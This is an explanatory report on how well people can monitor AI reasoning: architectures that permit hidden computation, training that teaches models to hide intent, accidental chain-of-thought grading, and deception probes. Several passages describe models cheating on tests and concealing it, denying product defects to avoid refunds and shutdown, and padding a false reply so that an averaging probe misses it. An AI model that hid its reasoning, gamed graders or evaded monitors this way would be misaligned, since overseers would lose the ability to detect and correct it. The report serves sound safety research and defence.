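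The table uses the same imaginary 30-layer model. How much the model can reason out of sight depends on what can return to the bottom layer for another round of processing.

| Design | What returns to the bottom | Depth in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One readable token | 30 |
| Looped, four rounds per token | Activations three times, then a token | 120 |
| Continuous thought, 10,000 steps | Activations only | 300,000 |
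| Full-bandwidth, 10,000 tokens | A token and activations together | 300,000 |
| Text diffusion, 48 rounds | Draft tokens and activations | 1,440, or 30 if people can read what passes between rounds |

**Looped models**, also called recurrent-depth models, run some or all of their layers more than once before producing each token, so a developer gets more out of a model of a given size. The number of loops varies widely. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum analysis from September 2026, takes its figures from an AI-written summary of the literature. In that summary, Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training and could run with 64. Ouro used four. Loopie, the largest looped model in the summary, used two, which suggests that a few loops are currently more worthwhile than many.

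A looped model's depth is limited as long as its loops start afresh with each token. Sheffield and colleagues point to a variant without this limit. In all transformers, attention reads from a stored memory of earlier tokens, called the KV cache. Normally a layer can read only what the layers below it produced. But if the early loops of a new token can read what the late loops of an earlier token stored, information can pass through the loops repeatedly without ever becoming text, and depth grows with the length of the text. A supplier's assurance that its model "only loops a few times" would not rule this out.

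**Continuous-thought models** reason without writing text. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds the activations it would normally use to choose a token directly back in as its next input. A standard transformer's depth grows roughly with L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the length of the text and D the number of values per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that continuous thought multiplies this depth by the number of thinking steps if people cannot read the thoughts. Sheffield and colleagues treat a model that reasons in invented symbols the same way. A monitor could record every discrete token in such a model's scratchpad without learning much.

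**Full-bandwidth models** are harder to oversee because they still produce ordinary text. A standard transformer sends only the new token back to its bottom layer. With Gemma3-1B's vocabulary, that token holds at most 18 bits of information, while the top layer's activations, which are not sent back, come to more than 18,000 bits. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine the activations with the new token and use the result as the next input. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

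Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. The models matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. Before instruction training, they also tended to write shorter reasoning, as one would expect if they kept intermediate results in their activations. The effect was weaker after instruction training. The researchers suspect this is because the example answers came from models that had to write everything out, so training on the model's own answers might preserve the shorter style.

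Wang and colleagues note that their design does not increase the number of successive steps. A standard 30-layer model also goes through 300,000 layers to write 10,000 tokens. But it passes through a readable token 9,999 times on the way, while the full-bandwidth model has a path that never does. If the heater assistant worked like this, it could write two bland sentences about being polite while comparing the defect report with the refund target in its activations. The experiments don't show a model doing this, but the design removes the reason to expect that it couldn't.

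Estimates of depth differ for recurrent networks, which update a running internal state with each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that a recurrent network gets deeper as the text gets longer. Sheffield and colleagues count some modern recurrent networks as only moderately deeper than transformers, because a much shallower circuit could produce the same results in parallel. Both groups worry about memory that stores activations between conversations. If the heater assistant kept its notes on a customer as stored activations and updated them at each contact, the number of layers and the length of the text would no longer limit the unread reasoning behind its next answer.

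### What the DiffusionGemma study found

A text diffusion model revises a whole block of text at once instead of writing from left to right. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises it repeatedly until it settles. Between rounds, it passes on the readable draft tokens along with a list of numbers for each position that blends the likely tokens there. These numbers are not readable on their face.

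The depth depends heavily on whether those blends are classified as readable by people. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 steps if they are not, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 for the matching standard model, Gemma 4. If they are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The 608,016 figure assumes the maximum of 48 rounds, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the figure to about a third.

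The researchers then tested whether the blends were readable. They stripped each blend down to its most likely tokens and ran the model on coding, mathematics and science problems. It matched the unmodified model when they kept only the top eight tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. They then examined the surviving tokens on 800 real user prompts. With the 3% cut-off, more than 85% of the tokens, even in the earliest rounds, matched or resembled words at or near the same place in the final text, so the blends seem to hold mostly guesses about wording. With the top-eight rule, many of the leftover tokens fitted no category, and Engels and colleagues could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

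DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well on a set of tests in which a monitor reads a model's output and infers how the model reached its answer. The length of the answers may partly explain this result. DiffusionGemma writes a long answer in many blocks and passes only finished text from one block to the next, so over long stretches it behaves like an ordinary model.

Within a block, the final text can mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told it to answer before explaining. The model drafted 9, then changed it to the correct answer, 8, after the explanation had taken shape further down. In another case, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. Sometimes it wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced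 it, so the finished answer didn't show a digit that the calculation had needed.

With an assistant of this type, the drafts would be part of the heater company's evidence. The assistant could write in a draft that the batch is on the defect list, use that fact to compose its reply, and overwrite the sentence before the text is final. Software that saved only the final text would not keep that sentence, the most useful one.

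Under Redwood's rules, DiffusionGemma has a high depth regardless of these experiments, because the blends are not symbols that the model learned from human material. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that this kind of interpretation will keep working as models grow. Engels and colleagues caution that DiffusionGemma's design pushes the blends towards the meanings of real words, and that a model with a different design, or one trained heavily on results alone, could be much more opaque. The two groups mainly disagree about whether studying a finished model can show that its design is acceptable. A sensible working rule is to count such a model at its higher depth until someone has done that study, and to repeat the study whenever the developer retrains the model.

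### Models that pass activations to one another

Hidden reasoning can also spread across several models. Suppose the heater company splits its assistant into one agent that searches the internal files and another that talks to customers. If the search agent sends its findings as text, the company can save the message and compare it with the reply to the customer, but if it sends activations, the company has no message to read. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes the same problem in audits generally, where an auditor sees the action an agent finally takes but not the private state that shaped it.

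Researchers have tried passing several kinds of internal data from one model to another. *Beyond tokens* (2026) sorts them into embeddings (the numbers that represent a token on its way into the model), hidden states (the outputs of a layer), individual activations from inside a layer, and the KV cache. Copies of the same model can share caches directly, according to *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), while different models generally need a trained translator between them. Many companies run large teams of identical agents, so sharing between copies is likelier as well as easier.

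Developers so far have little reason to have agents exchange activations instead of text. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) notes that deployed agent systems still exchange text, the one format that every model shares. It cites reports of better reasoning from trained activation channels, but also a controlled study in which such a channel matched text and never beat it. Another study it cites found that agents can appear to communicate through activations while the channel carries very little information. Developers would therefore lose little today under a rule that agents exchange only text. Such a rule would be harder to introduce once products depended on activation channels.

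Depth alone would not reveal the switch, because connecting a thousand agents through activations may barely lengthen the longest path if each agent already feeds its own activations back at every token. The connection still lets all of them work together out of sight. Sheffield and colleagues propose also measuring the largest total amount of computation in any group of models that interact without readable text between them.

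### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Until September 2026, most of this concerned research models. On 1 September, the technology publication The Information, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development, reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, Astra, with recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reaction. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Neuralese is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people cannot read.

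Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, found several experts who worried less about Astra than about its successors, fearing that OpenAI would make the technique normal and that competitors would take it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that investigators had reconstructed the Hugging Face break-in largely by reading the agents' chains of thought.

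OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, Astra included, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, for reasons that did not depend on architecture. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models.

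If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from the designs that feed activations back at every token. The machine-learning writer Raschka argued that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. It adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers or a bigger model would. The forum analysis similarly concluded that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. Its author guessed that Astra uses three or four loops.

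Greenblatt replied that the statement was consistent with OpenAI having trained Astra to use many loops but running it with few. Adding layers to a model means training a new one, but giving a looped model more depth might only require changing a setting, perhaps after a little extra training, and OpenAI could do that as soon as a competitor pulled ahead. He asked whether Astra could run much deeper and perform better as a result, whether its ability to reason without text had jumped above the trend, and whether the design made large increases in depth more natural in future models. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him back to Pachocki's post.

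Outsiders also could not check the factor of two, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, Astra's was secret too, and Pachocki did not explain how he had counted. GPT-4 is also an old model to compare against. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced. At the pace they project for ordinary transformers, even a doubling in depth would take three to four years.

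People also disagree about whether a factor of two is small. One earlier proposal, quoted in the forum analysis, set the limit at 100,000 successive operations without readable text. By the same author's count, GPT-3 needs about 400 per pass, so it could loop 250 times before exceeding that limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks this limit is far too high. Circuit complexity experts he consulted told him that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low, and he called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

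Some evidence supports Irving. The forum analysis cites a finding that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can complete without writing any reasoning, measured by how long the task takes a person. At that rate, doubling the layers would let a model complete tasks about six times as long. The estimate is shaky, as the author acknowledges, and extra loops probably help less than extra layers. But it is a reason not to treat a doubling as harmless just because multiplying by thousands would be worse.

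OpenAI found in its tests that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors. Pachocki's explanation for the wider decline does not include architecture. Sheffield and colleagues consider the public evidence consistent with extra depth being a significant part of the cause, but say the cause is unclear. Distinguishing between these explanations would require something like comparing the same model at different loop counts, which only OpenAI could do.

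If the heater company builds its assistant on a downloadable model, an engineer can use the published design to estimate the model's depth in an afternoon and check whether anything besides text is fed back into the first layer. If it builds on Astra, the company has to take the depth on trust, like everyone else outside OpenAI, and should not assume that the number of loops will stay the same after the next update.

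## Keeping written reasoning informative during training

A model's design limits how much it can compute without writing anything, and its training shapes what it writes. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then usually use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or a second language model that reads the attempt. If the grader reads the chain of thought as well as the answer, the model can get a higher score by writing different reasoning, even if its behavior stays the same.

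### How grading can teach a model to hide its intent

Suppose the heater company trains its assistant with a reward for avoiding refunds, and an engineer finds passages in the assistant's reasoning such as "if I mention the fault, we will owe a refund". The engineer adds a penalty for such passages. The assistant can avoid the penalty by no longer letting refunds influence its answers, but then it loses the reward for avoiding them. If it gives the same answers as before and leaves the passages out, it avoids the penalty and keeps the reward. Training favours this second option because it scores higher.

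In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model against a monitor that reads its chain of thought can leave bad behaviour in place while making it harder to see in the reasoning. OpenAI bases its policy of not grading reasoning on this result.

Bakker and Anwar produced the same effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They trained it to write short programs that passed a set of visible tests without alerting a monitor that read its reasoning, and used hidden tests to check whether the programs worked. For closer study, they picked a point in training where the model was concealing a lot. At that point, 86.3% of the programs cheated, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Because of how the point was chosen, these figures illustrate how bad the problem can get but give little indication of how often it arises.

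Some rules about reasoning are much safer. If the company rewards the assistant for reasoning in English, the assistant can still write about refunds. Problems arise when one reward depends on conduct that another reward discourages the model from describing.

### Rewarding only the answer

Baker and colleagues advised developers to train only against monitors that have access to the output but not the chain of thought. The heater company could follow this advice by penalising false denials in the reply and never scoring the reasoning.

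Supervising only the answer protects the reasoning less than it seems to. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which this supervision can still affect the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. The reasoning also comes before the answer and influences it, so if bland reasoning makes an acceptable answer more likely, it will tend to precede high scores, and training will reinforce it along with the answer. The paper introduces a mitigation for each problem.

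A developer can make the reasoning less informative without rewarding anything. Haskins and colleagues (2026) built a case very similar to the heater assistant. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on invented documents. The documents taught it to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that reads its reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detects concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning. In Bakker and Anwar's reproduction, the original model explicitly denied a real defect in 0.7% of the conversations about defective products, and the retrained model did so in 55.6%. A monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. A company that trains its assistant on internal documents should therefore check whether those documents describe how it monitors the assistant.

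Training for brevity is a more ordinary source of pressure on written reasoning, since shorter reasoning costs less to run. Bakker and Anwar rewarded GPT-OSS-120B for short reasoning that still led to correct answers, and had a judge model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility. On a set of hard science questions, the combined score fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48, after 200 training steps.

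Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning more informative. Earlier work had found that training on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, sometimes improves monitorability in its early stages without anyone aiming for it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) confirmed this for some models and subject areas but not others. The result depended heavily on the training data, especially its diversity.

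### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI accidentally graded the chain of thought while training several models, despite its policy against doing so. It disclosed this in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, after a new automated system found the problem in past training runs. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

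In March 2026, OpenAI restated its commitment not to put direct pressure on the reasoning of its leading models. The same post promised new monitoring measurements starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which turned out to be one of the models whose reasoning OpenAI had graded. A written policy is therefore weak evidence of how a model was trained.

OpenAI showed a draft of its investigation to outside researchers, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* weighs the evidence. OpenAI had found that giving a grader access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the grader's scores. It had also found that a monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the monitorability score.

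The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about rare statements. Graders with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader marked it down each time, this would affect about 15 in a million attempts overall (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same.

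A monitor would probably still catch such a model if it tried to do something harmful, because the reasoning behind that particular action would still be there. But overseers would lose the earlier warning that the model had such a goal. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading suppressed evidence of this kind.

The scale of commercial training makes small effects hard to dismiss. The reviewer roughly estimated that the whole run might have covered ten trillion tokens, and OpenAI's comparison of graders was too coarse to rule out a change in 1% of scores. Combined with the 1.5% share, this means up to 1.5 billion tokens could have been affected, which is plausibly more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of this problem has used. OpenAI also ran its own experiments, and all but one put more samples under pressure than any of the released models had experienced.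 The reviewer found these convincing for the features they covered, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but rare admissions of bad intent might respond differently.

How much OpenAI's post should reassure outsiders depends on how much they trust the company. OpenAI added important details after the reviewer asked for them, but supported some claims with evidence it did not share. The reviewer wrote that the post would not convince anyone who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively.

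Anthropic has made the same mistake. According to Redwood Research, graders could see the chain of thought in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That is about five times the share for GPT-5.4 Thinking, although the companies may count differently. The review gives no measurement of the effect on Anthropic's models.

The reviewer also warned against focusing only on accidental grading. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model may inherit reasoning habits that nobody detected in the older one. One reader replied that imitation could do harm even when the older model's reasoning is perfectly readable, because the new model may learn that reasoning is supposed to look nice.

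### Measuring what a model could hide

Two measurements can help developers notice that a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable before the model deceives anyone. No-CoT (chain-of-thought) capability is the difficulty of the problems a model can solve without writing any reasoning, which indicates how much the model still depends on written reasoning. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions to change or leave out parts of its written reasoning. A model with high controllability might be able to remove incriminating parts of its reasoning if it had a motive to.

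OpenAI released a test of controllability called CoT-Control in March 2026. It contains more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. The problems cover science, coding and the use of software tools. The instruction might be to reason only in lowercase letters, to avoid certain words the problem naturally calls for, or to add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of attempts in which the reasoning follows the instruction.

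OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, and the leading ones scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They understood the instructions and often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but still failed. Scores rose slightly when a model was told that someone was monitoring it. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would raise scores further, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

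Larger models scored somewhat higher on controllability, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning lowered the score. When researchers trained OLMo-3-7B, a small open-weight model, on mathematics, its controllability fell by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time, but said it did not know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

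The test measures how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning, as a proxy for how well it can conceal things there. A model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase may still be able to leave out one sentence about refunds, and a model that can do both may never have a reason to leave it out. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) calls it an open question whether higher controllability lowers monitorability, but cites a finding that controllability predicted which models would obscure their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring.

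### How the picture changed during 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale of its leading models did not meaningfully degrade monitorability. The March results looked even more encouraging, because more training seemed to make reasoning harder for models to control. In November 2026, an OpenAI study of a model's whole development, from pretraining onwards, largely overturned this optimism. The researchers used the model's capability without a chain of thought and its ability to control its chain of thought as proxies for monitorability, and called both imperfect.

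The November study found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, whereas the March study found a drop. The results do not strictly contradict each other, because the March drop came from one small model trained on mathematics, where nothing rewards a model for following instructions about its reasoning. Commercial training covers far more than mathematics and often rewards following instructions, so the skill may spread to the chain of thought. This may not take much training. *The First Few Tokens Matter* cites work by Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh in which a small amount of fine-tuning raised controllability. Whatever the explanation, developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low.

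OpenAI found that training on data written by other models can also raise controllability. The inheritance that Redwood's reviewer worried about is therefore a practical concern, since a developer can follow every rule about grading and still pass on the problem through its training examples.

The study's findings on pretraining and architecture concern no-CoT capability. Some architectural changes increase it, and so does lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

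perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each correct token)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better prediction lowers perplexity. The link between perplexity and silent reasoning makes sense because a model must make each prediction in a single pass through its layers, so learning to predict better probably means learning to do more of the work in that pass.

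*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post of 5 December, provides more evidence for the link. It compiles results showing that a model's perplexity after pretraining correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without written reasoning. A looped architecture can increase the effect. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, because newer models also differ in size and data, but it is consistent with OpenAI's result. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published perplexity scores for their models. draganover asks every leading developer to publish how those scores relate to the length of task its models can complete without written reasoning, as OpenAI already has.

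Developers can protect a model's habit of writing down its reasoning by taking care not to grade the chain of thought during training. But the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, and as perplexity falls, the model will probably have less need to write its reasoning down.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also make it more informative. The obvious method is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly from its reasoning. According to Bakker and Anwar, earlier attempts brought only limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a right-or-wrong score gives little information about how the reasoning should change. The method also rewards the model for satisfying one particular monitor.

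Bakker and Anwar add a separate training stage that uses no monitor and rewards reasoning for how much it helps predict the model's own answer. This stage maximises the conditional mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

To estimate this, the training program samples several attempts at the same prompt. It then takes each answer and asks how probable the model would find it after its own reasoning, compared with the average over the reasoning from all the attempts:

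reward = (1/length of o) × [log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, zₖ) over all attempts k)]

Here x is the prompt, z is the reasoning in one attempt, o is the answer that followed it, and zₖ is the reasoning in attempt k. Suppose the heater assistant makes four attempts, and in its reasoning it plans to deny the fault in two of them and to disclose it in the other two. The reply "no known fault" has a probability of 0.9 after a plan to deny and 0.1 after a plan to disclose, so the average is 0.5. Before dividing by length, the reward for a denial that follows a plan to deny is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the reasoning in all four attempts were the same two bland sentences, the reply would be equally probable after each and the reward would be zero.

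The method focuses on the least informative attempts. Once an attempt ranks above the 75th percentile for its prompt, making it more informative doesn't raise its score further.

Bakker and Anwar add another rule meant to prevent private codes. A model could satisfy the formula by using "the weather is nice" to mean "deny the fault", which would predict the answer perfectly but would be uninformative to a reader. The rule penalises changes to the answers that follow from a given piece of reasoning. If "the weather is nice" did not lead to denials before this stage, the rule penalises the model for making it do so. The model can still change which reasoning it writes, so it may describe a lie more openly or switch to a different line of reasoning that ends in an honest answer.

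They tested the method on the two models described earlier whose reasoning had become misleading. As a control, they trained versions that earned a reward simply for writing more.

| Measure | Before | After the new training | After a reward for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model: programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Coding model: cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
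| Support model: real defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% | 15.8% |
| Support model: denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |

The length reward cut the support model's denials mainly by making it refuse to answer, which it did in 67% of the conversations about defects. Rewarding length also did almost nothing to improve detection. The new training cut the share of the coding model's programs that cheated and escaped the monitor from about 85% to about 17%, and the share of the support model's defect conversations that ended in an undetected denial from about 34% to under 2%. The monitor's false positive rate in the coding test rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%.

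The training reduced the misbehaviour itself, although honesty was not part of the reward. The coding model produced working programs 48.6% of the time, up from 11.2%, mostly by switching to reasoning that it already associated with correct code. This would not help a model that had never learned to behave honestly. The support model still denied nearly a quarter of real defects, so no heater company should use it with customers.

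Without the penalty on changed meanings, the support model no longer denied any defects in this test, and the coding model cheated less. But the coding model also produced far fewer working programs, and the monitor wrongly flagged 20.1% of the programs written without cheating.

After the compression experiment, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80.2% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost score. The method also helped a model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model's reasoning became shorter, but a monitor that read part of it got better at predicting whether the answer would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe answers, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%.

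A model could also game the formula by copying its final answer into its reasoning. When Bakker and Anwar deleted the copies they found, the monitorability gains hardly changed.

#### Whether this repeats the original mistake

The method still puts pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI advises against, but the score doesn't depend on whether the reasoning looks good. A plan to lie that leads to a lie scores as well as a plan to tell the truth that leads to the truth, so hiding the plan doesn't raise the score.

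Written reasoning can still contain information in a form that people can't use. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) showed that reasoning must share information with the output for monitoring to work, but that this isn't enough, because a monitor may fail to extract the information. The penalty on changed meanings discourages a private code but doesn't rule one out.

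The formula also rewards information about the answer but not about the motive. "I will tell the customer there is no known fault" predicts the reply almost perfectly, yet omits the defect report and the refund target. Combined with the log of opened files, that sentence might be enough to establish the contradiction, but it would not explain why the assistant lied. If the assistant denies every fault automatically and in the same words, its answers barely vary, so the reward has almost nothing to measure.

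Bakker and Anwar acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well the gains would hold up after further training or against a model that adapts to avoid detection. The calculation would also take much more compute on longer agent tasks. *Learning to Be Monitored*, another 2026 paper, compares several ways to train for monitorability, including reinforcement learning with a judge model. Using a judge reintroduces the risk that the model learns to write whatever the judge scores highly. The paper partly addresses this by measuring results with three other monitors.

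### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has also tried leaving the chain of thought alone and asking for an honest account in a separate report. In its work on confessions, a model first answers as usual and then reports whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A grader scores the report only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer.

Separating the rewards removes the original conflict. If the heater assistant earned a reward by avoiding a refund, it keeps that reward even if it later admits that it denied a known fault. Admitting this earns more than covering it up, provided the grader can tell the difference. The developer also never has to penalise the chain of thought, which remains available as separate evidence.

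This approach is weakest when the grader can't find out what happened, because a report that hides misconduct then scores as well as an honest one. The model may learn to confess only what graders tend to find, which would repeat the original mistake. The heater company could reduce this risk by training on cases where its log shows what happened, such as conversations in which the assistant opened the defect report. However, honesty in those cases might not carry over to cases without a log.

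A confession is also written after the event, and UK AISI's cheating tests showed how unreliable such accounts can be. Confession training tries to make them more reliable, but the same model still writes the answer, the reasoning and the confession, so one weakness could corrupt all three. The heater company should treat an admission as a good reason to investigate, and give much less weight to a report that admits nothing.

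### A checklist for the training pipeline

The heater company may train its own assistant or buy one. A buyer can't carry out most of these checks, but it can ask the supplier for the results.

1. List every grader in the pipeline and the exact text it receives. Include graders for tone, safety and length, which a team may add late and without thinking of them as judges of reasoning. Remove the chain of thought before the text reaches any of them.

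2. Detect accidental grading automatically. In a short trial run, an engineer can insert a unique marker into the reasoning and search for it in everything the graders receive. The same search should run throughout training and stop the run if reasoning turns up. OpenAI found its mistakes only after releasing the models, so old runs need scanning too.

3. Where a reward concerns only the wording of the reply, apply it only to the tokens of the reply. This reduces the pressure that reaches the reasoning, although habits can still spread from one to the other.

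4. Record which model wrote each training example and whether the example includes reasoning. Search the data for descriptions of the company's own monitors, and keep them out unless there is a strong reason to include them.

5. Treat any reward for short reasoning as pressure on the evidence. Measure what a monitor can detect before and after, and count the loss against the money saved.

6. Save a copy of the model before each training stage, and measure no-CoT capability, controllability and monitorability on every copy. A score for the finished model can't show which stage did the damage. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its monitorability score, so a smaller developer does not have to start from nothing.

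7. Add tests for rare statements that matter, because an average score can hide their loss. For the heater assistant, that means checking whether it still mentions refunds in its reasoning when refunds demonstrably change its answer.

8. If a stage trains the model to be more monitorable, test it with monitors that played no part in the training. Repeat the test after any later stage, since the gains may not last.

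9. Decide in advance which results will stop the run, and write them down. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run.

10. Publish the monitorability results, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends, and report any accidental grading along with the share of training it affected and the tests that could have missed its effects.

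## Giving monitors access to the model's internal activity

A monitor that can read a model's activations has evidence even when the model writes no reasoning. The tool that needs the least compute is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. But the weights are learned from examples, and the probe can learn some other feature that the examples share instead of learning to recognise a lie.

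### How a linear probe works

The heater company would first collect conversations in which the assistant answers questions about faults, and label each answer as honest or deceptive. It would then run the conversations through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. This gives a list of numbers, h, for each token.

Next, a program fits one weight for each number in the list, plus a constant, b. The score for a token is

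score = w · h + b

where w · h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products. The usual fitting method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights and the constant so that deceptive examples tend to score above zero and honest ones below. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive ones and uses the difference as the weights.

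An answer contains many tokens, so the monitor averages their scores. To set a threshold, the company runs the probe on a separate set of honest answers and picks the score that only a small share of them, such as 1%, exceed.

Suppose the layer had just two numbers per token, the weights were 2 and −1, and b was −0.5. The assistant's false reply, "No known fault.", might then score as follows.

| Token | Activations | Calculation | Score |
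|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.8 − 0.3 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| known | 0.6, 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 | 0.2 |
| fault | 1.1, 0.1 | 2.2 − 0.1 − 0.5 | 1.6 |
| . | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.8 − 0.7 − 0.5 | −0.4 |

The average token score is 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.4 the monitor flags the reply. But if the assistant adds 36 tokens of harmless advice that score −0.5 each, the average falls to −0.39 and the monitor no longer flags the reply, even though it still contains the same false sentence.

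*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Google DeepMind. The team's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks rather than deception, but they work the same way. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts. The team's preferred probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest result. It missed 3% of those attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

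### Early results and the problem of transfer

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an influential deception probe in 2025. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the probe's training examples, which pair instructions to be honest or deceptive with the openings of factual statements. The probe learns from the last five tokens of each opening. Apollo reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues at UK AISI repeated the experiment, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive answers caught to 73.2%.

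Apollo trained its probe on models that were following instructions to deceive, but a company needs to catch lies that nobody asked for. Liars' Bench, a benchmark from late 2025, tests whether detectors work across different kinds of lies. Cooney and colleagues report that the Apollo method did little better than guessing in many of the benchmark's settings.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, examined four of these tests more closely. They trained probes on direct fabrications from another dataset and applied them to Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open-weight model. The scores below are AUROCs, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

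| What the model lied about | Probe a fifth of the way up the layers | Probe two-thirds of the way up | Probe fitted to the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, in a persuasion game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
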